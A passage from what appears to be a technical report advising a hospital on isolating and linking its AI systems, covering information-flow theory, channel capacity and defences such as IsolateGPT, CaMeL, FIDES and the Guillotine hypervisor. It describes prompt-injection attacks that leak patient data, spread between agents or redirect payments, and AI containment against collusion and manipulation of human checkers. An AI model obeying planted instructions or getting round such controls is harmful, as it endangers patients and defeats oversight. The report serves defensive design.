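These conditions describe complete isolation, but a useful kernel also has permitted lines. Rushby's method was to cut these lines on paper. If programs A and B communicate through a shared object X, the method replaces X with two objects, one used only by A and the other only by B. He argued that if A and B are then isolated, X must have been their only connection. In his 1992 paper, he reported that others had since found a subtle flaw in this argument, although the method for proving complete isolation had needed only minor corrections. Disconnecting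 the permitted lines and looking for remaining effects is still a sensible test for the hospital, but a clean result should not be treated as proof.

The kernel's designers did not consider it a security problem for one program to delay the others, because the machine served a single purpose, but in a hospital a delay can harm a patient. A program with a clock might also learn something from how long it waited for its turn. With only four systems and one gateway, separate computers may now be simpler than a kernel that simulates them.

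### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Connecting components can reveal secrets that each one keeps when engineers test it alone. For example, suppose component A tosses a fair coin, publishes the result as a bit r (0 or 1), and sends r to component B. B holds a secret bit s, such as whether a patient has tested positive for an infection. B publishes s ⊕ r, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

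| Secret s | A publishes r | B publishes s ⊕ r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

B's output, s ⊕ r, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of s, so someone who sees only that output learns nothing about the patient. A's output, r, is a coin toss unrelated to the patient. But anyone who sees both outputs can recover s, because r ⊕ (s ⊕ r) = s. B was safe only as long as r stayed private, and A's designer had no reason to keep a coin toss private.

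A strict check would have caught this. If r stays the same and s changes, B's output changes, so B does not satisfy noninterference and has only the weaker property that its output looks random by itself. Whether components that pass a stricter test always remain safe together depends on the test.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example using "deducibility security", under which nothing an observer sees can rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Each of two systems counts the secret messages that enter or leave it. The first decides when to stop and sends a public "stop" signal, while the second stops when it receives such a signal. Each then publicly announces whether its total was odd or even. Either system may send extra secret messages at any time before it stops, so an observer can't infer anything about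 its secret inputs from the announcement. If the systems are connected so that each receives the other's secret messages and the first system's signal stops the second, every message between them adds one to both totals. If one then announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer can deduce that at least one secret message came from outside, which neither system would have revealed alone.

The same problem affects generalised noninterference, a version of the property for systems whose behaviour can vary. It requires that anything the observer sees could have occurred with any secret inputs. Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) shows that connecting two systems with this property can produce a system without it. The paper proposes a stronger property, restrictiveness, under which a secret input can't change the part of a system's state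 that governs its later visible behaviour. The second counting system isn't restrictive, because a secret input just before the stop signal arrives changes the total it then announces. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, prove that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system, even if messages pass both ways.

McCullough's counterexample didn't show which feature of the connection caused the failure. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) separated one-way connections from those with feedback, where the second system also sends messages to the first. The table combines McLean's results with the result for restrictiveness. In the table, "visible" means visible to the observer.

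| Property | What it requires | After a one-way connection | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any visible history could occur with any secret history | Holds | Holds |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a history leaves another possible history | Holds | Holds |
| Generalised noninterference | Any visible history could occur with any secret inputs | Holds | Can fail |
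| Restrictiveness | Secret inputs don't change the state behind later visible behaviour | Holds | Holds |

McLean's explanation is that all the properties he studied require that if two histories can occur, some mixture of them can occur too. With feedback, the two systems' histories must match on every message that passes between them in either direction. This leaves fewer possible histories, and the required mixture may not be among them. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that noninterference survives connection without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves it.

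Feedback between two systems can create a leak even when neither leaks on its own. In McLean's version of McCullough's example, each of two systems processes secret messages and, on a public signal to cancel, may announce that it had nothing to cancel. If both systems are fast enough, each makes this announcement half the time regardless of the secret activity, so it leaks nothing. When they are connected in a loop, a secret message can circulate between them, keeping one of them busy. With no secret messages, both make the announcement a quarter of the time, but with a message in the loop they never both do. A malicious program can use that difference to send about 0.17 bits per signal by McLean's figure (0.16 by the probabilities he lists), or one yes-or-no answer for roughly every six signals.

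The properties that still hold when systems are connected with feedback have their own drawbacks. Noninference lets an added secret input change what the observer sees. Separability is simple and strong, and McLean favours it, but it rules out any effect of visible events on secret ones. For example, if the pharmacy could see a patient's weight, that weight couldn't affect a confidential part of her treatment.

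The hospital's three channels all run one way, towards the pharmacy orderer, but the patient record creates a feedback loop by carrying orders back to the note summariser. The hospital could limit feedback to between cases by giving the summariser a fixed copy of the record at the start of each case. McLean advises designers to avoid feedback wherever they can, and this is probably the most useful part of his work for the hospital. The hospital can't apply his theorems directly, because nobody has shown that its two language models satisfy any of these properties.

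Even with suitable components, a running system can leak information in ways the theorems don't rule out. Most of these properties concern which events are possible, not how likely they are, so a leak might go undetected if a secret changed the chance of a visible event from 50% to 1%. The properties can also fail when programmers turn a design into a program. Suppose the design allows the summariser to list a patient's medicines in any order. A program that put aspirin first whenever the record contained a psychiatric diagnosis would follow the design but still leak the diagnosis. The gateway could prevent this leak by sorting the list alphabetically.

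Several practical tools for checking programs, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce an even weaker condition. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each satisfy this condition but violate it when they run in parallel, so checking each program separately is not enough to show that the pair satisfies it.

### How much a typed message can carry

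Capacity is easier to calculate. Suppose that the scan reader sends one of 16 finding codes, a confidence value from 0 to 100, and one of four levels of urgency. The gateway adds the patient number itself, so the scan reader can't use it to carry information. The number of possible messages is:

16 × 101 × 4 = 6,464

The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is about 12.7. At one message a minute, the channel can carry about 18,200 bits a day, or 2.3 kilobytes, roughly a page of text. This figure leaves out timing. If the scan reader could choose which second of each minute its message arrived, the 60 choices would add 5.9 bits per message. The gateway can prevent this by releasing messages only at fixed times.

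The dose calculator is unlikely to need a confidence value to the nearest percentage point. Five levels would leave 320 possible messages, which is 8.3 bits per message and about 1.5 kilobytes a day. Halving the number of possible messages removes only one bit from each. Limiting how often the scan reader can send reduces capacity much more. If only ten scans a day lead to a blood thinner, ten messages would carry 83 bits, or about 10 bytes. The hospital might need more after a serious road accident, so instead of blocking the eleventh message, the gateway should alert staff when the number is unusually high.

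The limit holds for any code the sender and receiver could have agreed on, because the number of possible messages is limited. At 2.3 kilobytes a day, smuggling out a single 50-megabyte scan would take about 60 years. Unlike some of the security properties, limits of this kind also still hold when systems are connected. In the exclusive-or example, two one-bit outputs together revealed a secret that neither revealed alone, but they could never reveal more than two bits. The hospital can therefore add up the limits for its three channels, and no more than that total can pass through them.

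Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to an AI system's outputs to destroy hidden messages. Adding noise to a dose would be a poor idea, but the gateway could round each value to the precision the next system needs. This removes the extra digits, which are the least noticeable place to hide information.

The calculation covers only the routes that somebody has counted, and Lampson's list of other routes is not known to be complete. It also treats all bits as equally important. Whether a patient has a particular infection is a single bit, so even the smaller message, at eight bits, could reveal it. Making the channel narrower also wouldn't stop a false report that the patient's kidneys are healthy, because it is no longer than a true one.

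## Designing the channels and the container

Loading all the hospital's systems into one assistant with a shared memory would be a bad idea, although it would be the easiest way to connect them and many commercial AI assistants handle their add-on apps this way. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) shows that text from any app in such an assistant can change how the language model treats the others, because the model reads the descriptions of all the installed apps to decide which to use. In one test, a ride-hailing app's text included an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fares, and the model followed it.

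The shared memory also leaked information when nobody was attacking it. A user booking a doctor's appointment gave a health app his details, including his recent heart surgery. When he later asked for a flight, the assistant sent his medical history to the travel app because the app's description requested any personal information already on record.

### Who may talk to whom

IsolateGPT, the system that Wu and colleagues built to prevent this, gives each app its own compartment with its own language model and memory. Apps can't contact each other directly. Every message goes through a central hub, and ordinary software handles it at both ends, because a program that doesn't interpret text can't obey an instruction hidden in it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report stored on a cloud drive:

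1. A planning model in the hub chooses the email app for the job and notes that it will probably need the cloud drive app.
2. The email app's model works out that it can't fetch the file itself, so it asks the hub for an app that can.
3. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request and another for the answer. It uses temporary identifiers in place of the apps' names.
4. The email app fills in the request. Software drops the request if it doesn't fit the format. Otherwise, the hub asks the user for permission and passes it on.
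5. The cloud drive app carries out the request, and its answer returns through the hub in the same way, again with the user's permission.

The hub also compares each request with its original plan. If a malicious email causes the email app to request something outside that plan, the permission dialog shows a warning.

The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without compartments, both using GPT-4. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time against the version without compartments, while 7.6% of those against IsolateGPT reached a permission dialog, always with a warning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attack that reaches the dialog still fails if the user refuses. The researchers didn't test how often real users would refuse, and people who see many such dialogs may stop reading them.

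IsolateGPT performed as well as the unprotected version on the test tasks. For about three-quarters of the queries, it took less than 30% longer. The slowdown was greater when several apps had to work together, with queries taking 49 seconds on average instead of 25. A sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much. The timing tests granted every permission automatically, so they leave out the time a user would spend reading the permission dialogs.

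Compartments don't protect an app from the material it reads, so a malicious email can still take over the email app. Wu and colleagues aim only to stop the attack from spreading. They also found no reliable way to check free text automatically, so the user has to screen it. Later designs rely more on rules that software can enforce. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several of these designs alongside IsolateGPT. Among them, Progent lets operators program what each tool may do, while CaMeL and FIDES control how untrusted data can affect an agent's actions.

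The hospital can use a hub without the planning model. Its three handovers are the same for every patient, so an engineer can list the permitted links once and set the gateway to block everything else. An attacker then has no planner to manipulate. The gateway is ordinary software that connects only the systems on its list, so it also avoids the hundreds of extra combinations that a central AI system would create.

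### What a message may contain

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of message by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text has no limit. In one example, an assistant has to look for a meeting request in three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. A "reader" model receives the emails but may answer only yes or no. A "planner" model, which controls the calendar, receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details in a fixed format, and software copies them into the calendar without showing them to the planner. A malicious email could create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the planner do anything else.

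The same approach works for the hospital's messages, although every type leaves some room for error.

| Message | What it could tell the dose calculator | What a misled sender could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the patient has an allergy | Give the wrong answer |
| Code from a list | Which drug she is allergic to | Choose the wrong drug |
| Number within a range | Her weight | Give a plausible but false weight |
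| Free text | An unusual or unclear history | Pass an instruction to the next system |

*The Framing Gap* (2026) found that marking free text as data isn't enough to stop the receiving model from obeying instructions in it. Attackers could still extract secrets when untrusted text arrived through a separate, marked input, and also when the model had extra training to resist injected instructions. The leaks stopped when the researchers split the system into a planner and a reader that had no access to the secret. They tested only a simplified version of this split, but the result suggests that controlling what a model can see and do is safer than telling it what to ignore.

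Typed messages are less useful when the facts don't fit the fields. A letter might say that the patient stopped taking her blood thinner because of nosebleeds but may have started again. "Taking it" and "not taking it" would both be misleading. The hospital could add an "unclear" code that sends the case to a doctor along with the letter. Staff can test the fields on a few hundred old records first to see how often they would need this code. If they need it in one case in three, the channel will save less time than expected.

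The direction of a link involves a similar trade-off. IsolateGPT's links run both ways, so an app can request what it needs. A dose calculator missing the patient's weight, for example, could request it, whereas with a one-way link it could only wait. However, a return path would also allow the feedback that one-way links prevent.

The hospital can get most of the benefit without a return path, because the facts needed for a dose are known in advance. The gateway can check that they are all present and request any missing one in fixed words that don't depend on the calculator. If the patient's weight is still missing, the gateway can prompt a nurse to measure it. Two-way links are more valuable when the next question depends on the last answer, as in diagnosis.

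For a stricter one-way link, the hospital could buy a data diode, a network device that physically lets data through in only one direction. But a diode also blocks delivery receipts, so the receiver would have to detect lost messages itself, for example by checking for gaps in the message numbers.

### CaMeL

Types restrict the form of a message but don't show where its contents came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material.

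Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. The planner sees this request but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the reader, which can't use any tools, summarise them, and sends the result to the colleague. CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the system. Before the program uses a tool, ordinary software checks these tags against the operator's policy. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add another recipient.

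*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the planner's program runs, but it can't add a new step. The policy has to deal with harmful data in the existing steps. For example, if the program sends a summary to everyone on a list, only the policy can stop a confidential summary from reaching someone who shouldn't see it.

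Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from a rerun with newer models. CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. When the checks were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The guarantee about the program's steps therefore gives little protection by itself, and a strict policy can make the system much less useful. An operator needs to test the policy as carefully as the design.

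CaMeL's guarantee does not cover attacks that work because the user has asked the agent to obey a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In the rerun without policy checks, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, which gave control to whoever had written the file. The hospital should therefore ask a model for particular facts from a referral letter and never tell it to "do what the referral letter asks".

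The guarantee also doesn't extend to a system made by connecting protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request and emailed the data to the attacker.

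Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never sees the untrusted data. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Giving each agent its own CaMeL evidently stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but a determined attacker could still get around it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

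In the hospital, engineers should finalise each system's instructions before any patient arrives and let only typed values pass between systems. An engineer who built a sentence for the pharmacy orderer from the note summariser's text would recreate the flaw, however well each model was protected.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a model uses several pieces of data, its output gets the most restrictive combination. A result that depends on anything untrusted is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read it. For example, suppose that doctors and pharmacists may read a discharge letter, while doctors and psychiatrists may read a psychiatric note. For a summary of both:

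{doctors, pharmacists} ∩ {doctors, psychiatrists} = {doctors}

The pharmacist couldn't receive any of the summary, even if the model had ignored the psychiatric note. FIDES restricts the whole summary because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a language model's answer. If the hospital used such labels, the summariser would have to read documents in separate runs, or nearly all its output would be too restricted to send.

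Trust labels create the same difficulty. Once a planner reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is untrusted, and the policy may forbid it to act. FIDES therefore stores the email under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the email. If the planner needs information from the email, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to a fixed type. A policy might then allow the planner to act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted text.

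The guarantee, explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It stops secret data from being copied directly to places an observer can read. But an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses, the order it uses them in, timing, or the size of network messages. The researchers accept this because full noninterference would rule out almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the content is true. A malicious email could still cause the separate model to return an empty summary.

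In the researchers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
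|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled with the stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the failures were by design. In banking, several tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, a kind of request that CaMeL also excludes.

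In the test, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it, so the labels were guaranteed to be right, but a real hospital has to decide for itself which of its data an attacker could change. The researchers also left out the feature that limits answers to fixed types, because most of the tasks didn't need it. The test therefore supports tracking the source of data, but provides little evidence about how well typed answers work in practice.

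### What MCP and A2A leave to the operator

The hospital's suppliers may well offer systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A). The 2025 versions of both secure connections mainly with ordinary web technology. MCP specifies how a program can get permission to use a remote service, but makes this step optional. A2A requires encrypted connections in real use, and each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to log in to it. The hospital should check which versions its suppliers use, because both standards change often.

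These measures help a system establish whom it is dealing with, but the operator still has to decide what each system may do once it has logged in. Both protocols can carry free text as well as structured data, and neither can detect instructions planted in the text. The attack on the three CaMeL agents would work just as well over an encrypted link between authenticated agents.

If a supplier says its product "supports A2A", the hospital learns that the product can exchange messages, but little about whether it is safe to let the product do so. The hospital can use either protocol to deliver messages, but its own gateway has to reject free text, unlisted links and any skill that the hospital hasn't approved.

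### The gated sandbox and the leakage problem

The container has to control the systems' access to everything except each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose a sandbox for a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. It would keep the agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. The agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Each agent would also have its own sandbox, and firewalls would separate groups of agents so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds data.

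Complete isolation would be safest, but the market would then be of little use, because its value comes from affecting the real world. The researchers therefore prefer a sandbox with some openings, each of which operators define, monitor and control. The same openings that make the market useful could also let out a dangerous capability or start a chain of failures, a tension the researchers call the leakage problem. They offer no general solution, and suggest trying different designs in narrow, well-defined uses first.

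They also doubt that human checks would be enough, because a very capable system might manipulate the people checking it or give them too much to check. The hospital's systems are unlikely to manipulate anyone, but they could overload the pharmacists without any bad intent. If a pharmacist spends three minutes on each of ten blood thinner orders a day, the work takes half an hour. If the hospital later extends the system to 600 orders a day for all kinds of drugs, it takes 30 hours, or nearly four full-time pharmacists. If the hospital doesn't hire them, approvals will become much quicker and less careful. It should decide how many orders its pharmacists can properly review, and have the gateway hold back the rest.

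The hospital has to keep the channel that carries the order, because that channel makes its systems useful, but it can close others that contribute less. For example, suppliers often want a permanent connection to maintain their software, which could let patient records out or an untested update in. Staff could instead install updates from a file after testing them.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a far stricter container for AI systems that could threaten humanity. The container is a new kind of hypervisor, software that runs and supervises other software. An ordinary hypervisor shares processors with the programs it supervises, so traces of its activity in the shared hardware may reveal information about it to those programs. Guillotine would run the AI model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores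 would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor could pause the model, inspect its memory and run it one step at a time.

To use a disk or a network, the model would leave a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would examine the request and, if it seemed reasonable, operate the device itself. The model also couldn't write new code while running, which is meant to prevent it from improving itself.

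Seven administrators would set the model's confinement at one of six levels, from normal operation to the physical destruction of the data centre's equipment. Any three could tighten the restrictions, but loosening them would take five. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lost contact, the whole system would power down and disconnect.

The paper describes no working prototype, and the design would need specially made chips. The design also relies on a detector that recognises when a model is misbehaving, which may be the hardest part. Mickens and colleagues mention several possible ways to build one but treat the detector as a separate problem.

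A Guillotine hypervisor would refuse any connection from another Guillotine hypervisor, because the models they contain might otherwise work together to improve themselves. The design therefore uses isolation rather than supervised channels for the most dangerous systems. That reason doesn't apply to the scan reader and the dose calculator, which can't improve themselves or each other, but it would apply if the hospital replaced its two general models with much more capable ones that could write and run code.

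The hospital doesn't need equipment that floods its server room, but it can borrow some of Guillotine's cheaper ideas. The gateway should run on its own machine, which the AI systems can't modify. Any pharmacist on duty should be able to close a link, but reopening it should take two people. If the gateway fails, the links should close. Unlike Guillotine, the hospital should leave the AI systems running when the links are closed, so that staff can go back to reading the systems' results and carrying them by hand.

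### The hospital's channels

The weakest part of the original plan was having the note summariser report weight and kidney function. The hospital already stores both as numbers in its laboratory and ward databases, so ordinary software can send them straight to the dose calculator. An instruction planted in a letter then can't change these numbers. The summariser handles only what staff have written in words, such as an allergy mentioned in a referral letter.

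The design has five links, all of them one-way. The time limits and percentages are examples that the hospital's doctors would have to set.

| Link | Fields | Gateway rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader to dose calculator | One of 16 finding codes, five levels of confidence, four levels of urgency | Add the patient number from the scan request; send low-confidence findings to a radiologist; allow one message per scan |
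| Laboratory and ward databases to dose calculator | Kidney function, weight, units, time of measurement | Reject kidney results more than 24 hours old; ask a nurse to reweigh the patient if her weight differs by over 20% from the last one |
| Note summariser to dose calculator | Codes for allergies and medicines, with the source of each; "unclear" | Check that each source exists and belongs to the patient; send unclear cases to a doctor |
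| Dose calculator to pharmacy orderer | Drug code, amount, schedule | Hold until a pharmacist approves; pass on exactly the values she approved |
| Pharmacy orderer to patient record | Order number, drug code, amount, schedule | Block any order that differs from the approved dose; label it as placed by an AI system |

The gateway blocks everything else, including messages in the opposite direction. The note summariser gets a fixed copy of the record at the start of each case, so a new order can't affect the case that produced it. Both general models start afresh for each patient and can't run code, write files or use the internet. Each of the four systems runs on its own machine, connected only to the gateway.

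The third link needs one more rule, because it carries information that an attacker could influence. The summariser may add an allergy or a medicine to those already coded in the record, but it may not remove one. A letter can therefore make the system more cautious but not less. A false allergy could still delay a drug that the patient needs quickly, so the gateway should send any conflict to a doctor at once and mark it as urgent when the scan shows a clot.

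The pharmacy orderer on the fourth link may not need to be a language model. It receives three coded values and places an order with the same three. If the hospital's pharmacy software can accept them directly, a short conventional program would be enough. Replacing the model would also remove one of the two general models that might collude or misread the same letter. The hospital has a reason to keep the model only if ordering involves less predictable work, such as filling in different suppliers' forms.

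Suppose the referral letter for the patient with the clot contains a hidden instruction to report healthy kidneys and leave out her aspirin, and the summariser follows it. The instruction can't affect her kidney result, because that comes from the laboratory. If her record already lists aspirin, the gateway keeps it on the list. The summariser can't order anything itself. The pharmacist sees the proposed dose next to the scan, the kidney result and the letter.

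But if only the letter mentions aspirin, the gateway's rules will not detect that it is missing. Aspirin makes bleeding more likely in someone who takes a blood thinner, so this omission could seriously harm the patient. The hospital could have a model from another supplier read the letter too, and hold the order if the two lists of medicines differ. This would catch the omission unless the hidden instruction also worked on the second model. The patient's safety would then depend on the pharmacist reading the letter herself.

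## Testing how errors and attacks spread

A list of links and gateway rules doesn't show how often a false value will get past them, so the hospital has to plant faults in a copy of the system and track where they go. An accidental error spreads when the next system accepts a wrong value and works correctly from it. For a prompt injection to spread, a system must both obey the planted instruction and pass it on, so that the next system obeys it too.

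### A wrong unit and a poisoned note

Suppose a new patient weighs 180 pounds, or about 82 kilograms, and a nurse types 180 into a field for kilograms. The gateway accepts the figure because some patients weigh that much. Its rule about changes of more than 20% doesn't apply, since a new patient has no earlier weight. At one milligram per kilogram, the dose calculator would propose 180 milligrams of the blood thinner instead of 82. The error would also be harder to correct, because when somebody later enters the right weight, the gateway will flag it for being less than half the last one on record.

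A hidden instruction can do more damage if systems exchange free text. For example, the note summariser could copy one from a referral letter into its summary. The pharmacy orderer could then follow the instruction and copy it into the patient's record as a comment, where any other model might read it.

The hospital's typed fields would stop the instruction from spreading, but the letter stays on file. The summariser starts afresh for each patient, but it rereads the letter whenever this patient returns, so one letter can cause several false summaries even if the instruction never spreads. Staff therefore need a way to withdraw a letter as well as restart a model.

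### Layout and what each agent sees

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (April 2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues tested whether dividing a task among several agents makes them easier to misuse. In the tests, a malicious user asks for something harmful in a web browser, in a coding environment or on a desktop computer. The researchers compared 13 arrangements of agents, mainly using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed in four of these arrangements.

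| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| A coordinator directing four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists who can all message each other | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In the browser tests, each specialist under the coordinator could do one kind of thing, such as clicking or filling in forms. The researchers think the rise from 10% to 31% happened because a specialist asked to click a button can't see what the click is for. When the specialists could all message each other, each saw the whole goal, and they refused more often. A coordinator with a single assistant completed only 5% of the harmful tasks, so delegation alone didn't cause the rise.

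The chain did worst in the coding tests, where the work passed from design to coding, review and testing. A harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

No layout was safest everywhere, and the desktop tests included only 44 tasks, so the gap between 4.5% and 15.9% is five tasks. Results also varied widely by model. When the researchers changed the agents' roles in the browser tests, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. Giving agents a shared memory of all earlier events consistently helped in only one of six combinations of layout and environment.

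The more dangerous design, the coordinator with its four specialists, would have scored higher on an ordinary performance test. It completed 97.6% of the harmless browser tasks, compared with 92.9% for the single agent.

Hagag and colleagues studied deliberate misuse by a user, not injections or honest errors, so the percentages don't apply to the hospital, but the explanation probably does. The pharmacy orderer receives a drug code, an amount and a schedule, which aren't enough to show that the dose is wrong for this patient. A message too narrow to carry an instruction also leaves out the context a recipient would need to detect a problem. The hospital therefore has to put its checks where the whole case is visible, in the gateway and in front of the pharmacist.

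### When communication spreads errors and when it catches them

For the order to be right, the finding, the patient's facts and the dose must all be right. If each of these three stages is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, then the chance that all three are right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

If errors are independent, about 59 out of 1,000 patients would be affected by at least one, compared with 20 for a single stage. This is close to the worst case of 60, which would occur if no patient suffered two errors. If all the errors fell on the same patients, only 20 would be affected.

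A gateway that catches errors changes the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a central hub as a detector that notices a fixed share of errors, d. If somebody corrects whatever the gateway notices, the chance that all three stages are right becomes:

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − d))³

With d at two-thirds, this is 98.0%, so three connected stages would be as reliable as one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) looked for this effect in practice. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, layout and type of task, including financial analysis, web research and programming. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each layout had the same computing budget. In the "independent" layout, agents worked without contact and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised layout,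 a coordinator assigned the work and checked it.

The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with central coordination. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, not how often the agents failed. On average, independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, a single agent at 53.4% and centrally coordinated agents at 53.7%. Central coordination removed nearly all the extra failures from splitting up the work, but it didn't beat a single agent overall.

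The counts of factual mistakes are more useful to the hospital. Layouts in which agents or a coordinator checked the work had 22.7% fewer mistakes than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6% more. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers that are easy to check, so the result gives some support to typed messages.

More communication did not always reduce errors. Numerical errors that build up through rounding and unit conversion affected between 20.9% and 24.1% of cases at baseline and 18.3% with a central coordinator, but 26.4% when the coordinated agents could also message each other directly.

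In the hospital's isolated arrangement, a doctor and a pharmacist look at the results, so it isn't equivalent to Kim and colleagues' independent agents. Their finding is therefore little evidence about whether software would check better than those people do. It does suggest that a hospital would be making a mistake if it removed the people and merely joined the outputs together.

Giving an agent the title of reviewer isn't enough either, because a reviewer needs something to check a plausible statement against. In *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted one plausible but outdated statement about a data source in the first agent's instructions and followed it through six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the statement, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work.

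How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false statement that began with the coordinator reached every agent. One that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A central system can therefore limit the spread of other systems' errors but spread its own widely. The hospital's gateway and dose calculator are both central in this way. A wrong unit conversion in the gateway's own code would affect every patient.

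Xie and colleagues also built a check that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with confirmed facts, and sends contradicted claims back to the agent that made them. Depending on how strict it was, the check kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs. When it could detect false claims but not block them, it succeeded in only 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. Detection alone is nearly useless in such a system because the next agent has already acted on the message.

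Checks can also introduce errors. Suppose that a second system can overrule the first. It catches 80% of the first system's errors, but it also replaces a correct value with a wrong one in a share f of cases. If the first system is wrong 2% of the time, the final error rate is:

0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × f

This is below the original 2% only if f is less than about 1.6%. A fairly good checker could easily have a higher f. So when two systems disagree, the hospital should stop the order and ask a person rather than automatically follow either system. A false alarm then delays the order instead of producing a wrong dose.

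Communication could help the patient who weighs 180 pounds. Her referral letter may give her weight as 82 kilograms. In the gated arrangement, the summariser could report that weight, and the gateway could use it only to check the ward's figure. A hidden instruction could then create a false conflict and delay an order, or conceal a real conflict, but it couldn't change the weight used for the dose. The check would be useless if the referring doctor had copied the weight from the hospital's own record.

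### How injections spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most direct recent test of spread. The researchers studied messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one experiment, they gave one of six agents working on a shared coding project an idea to spread. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

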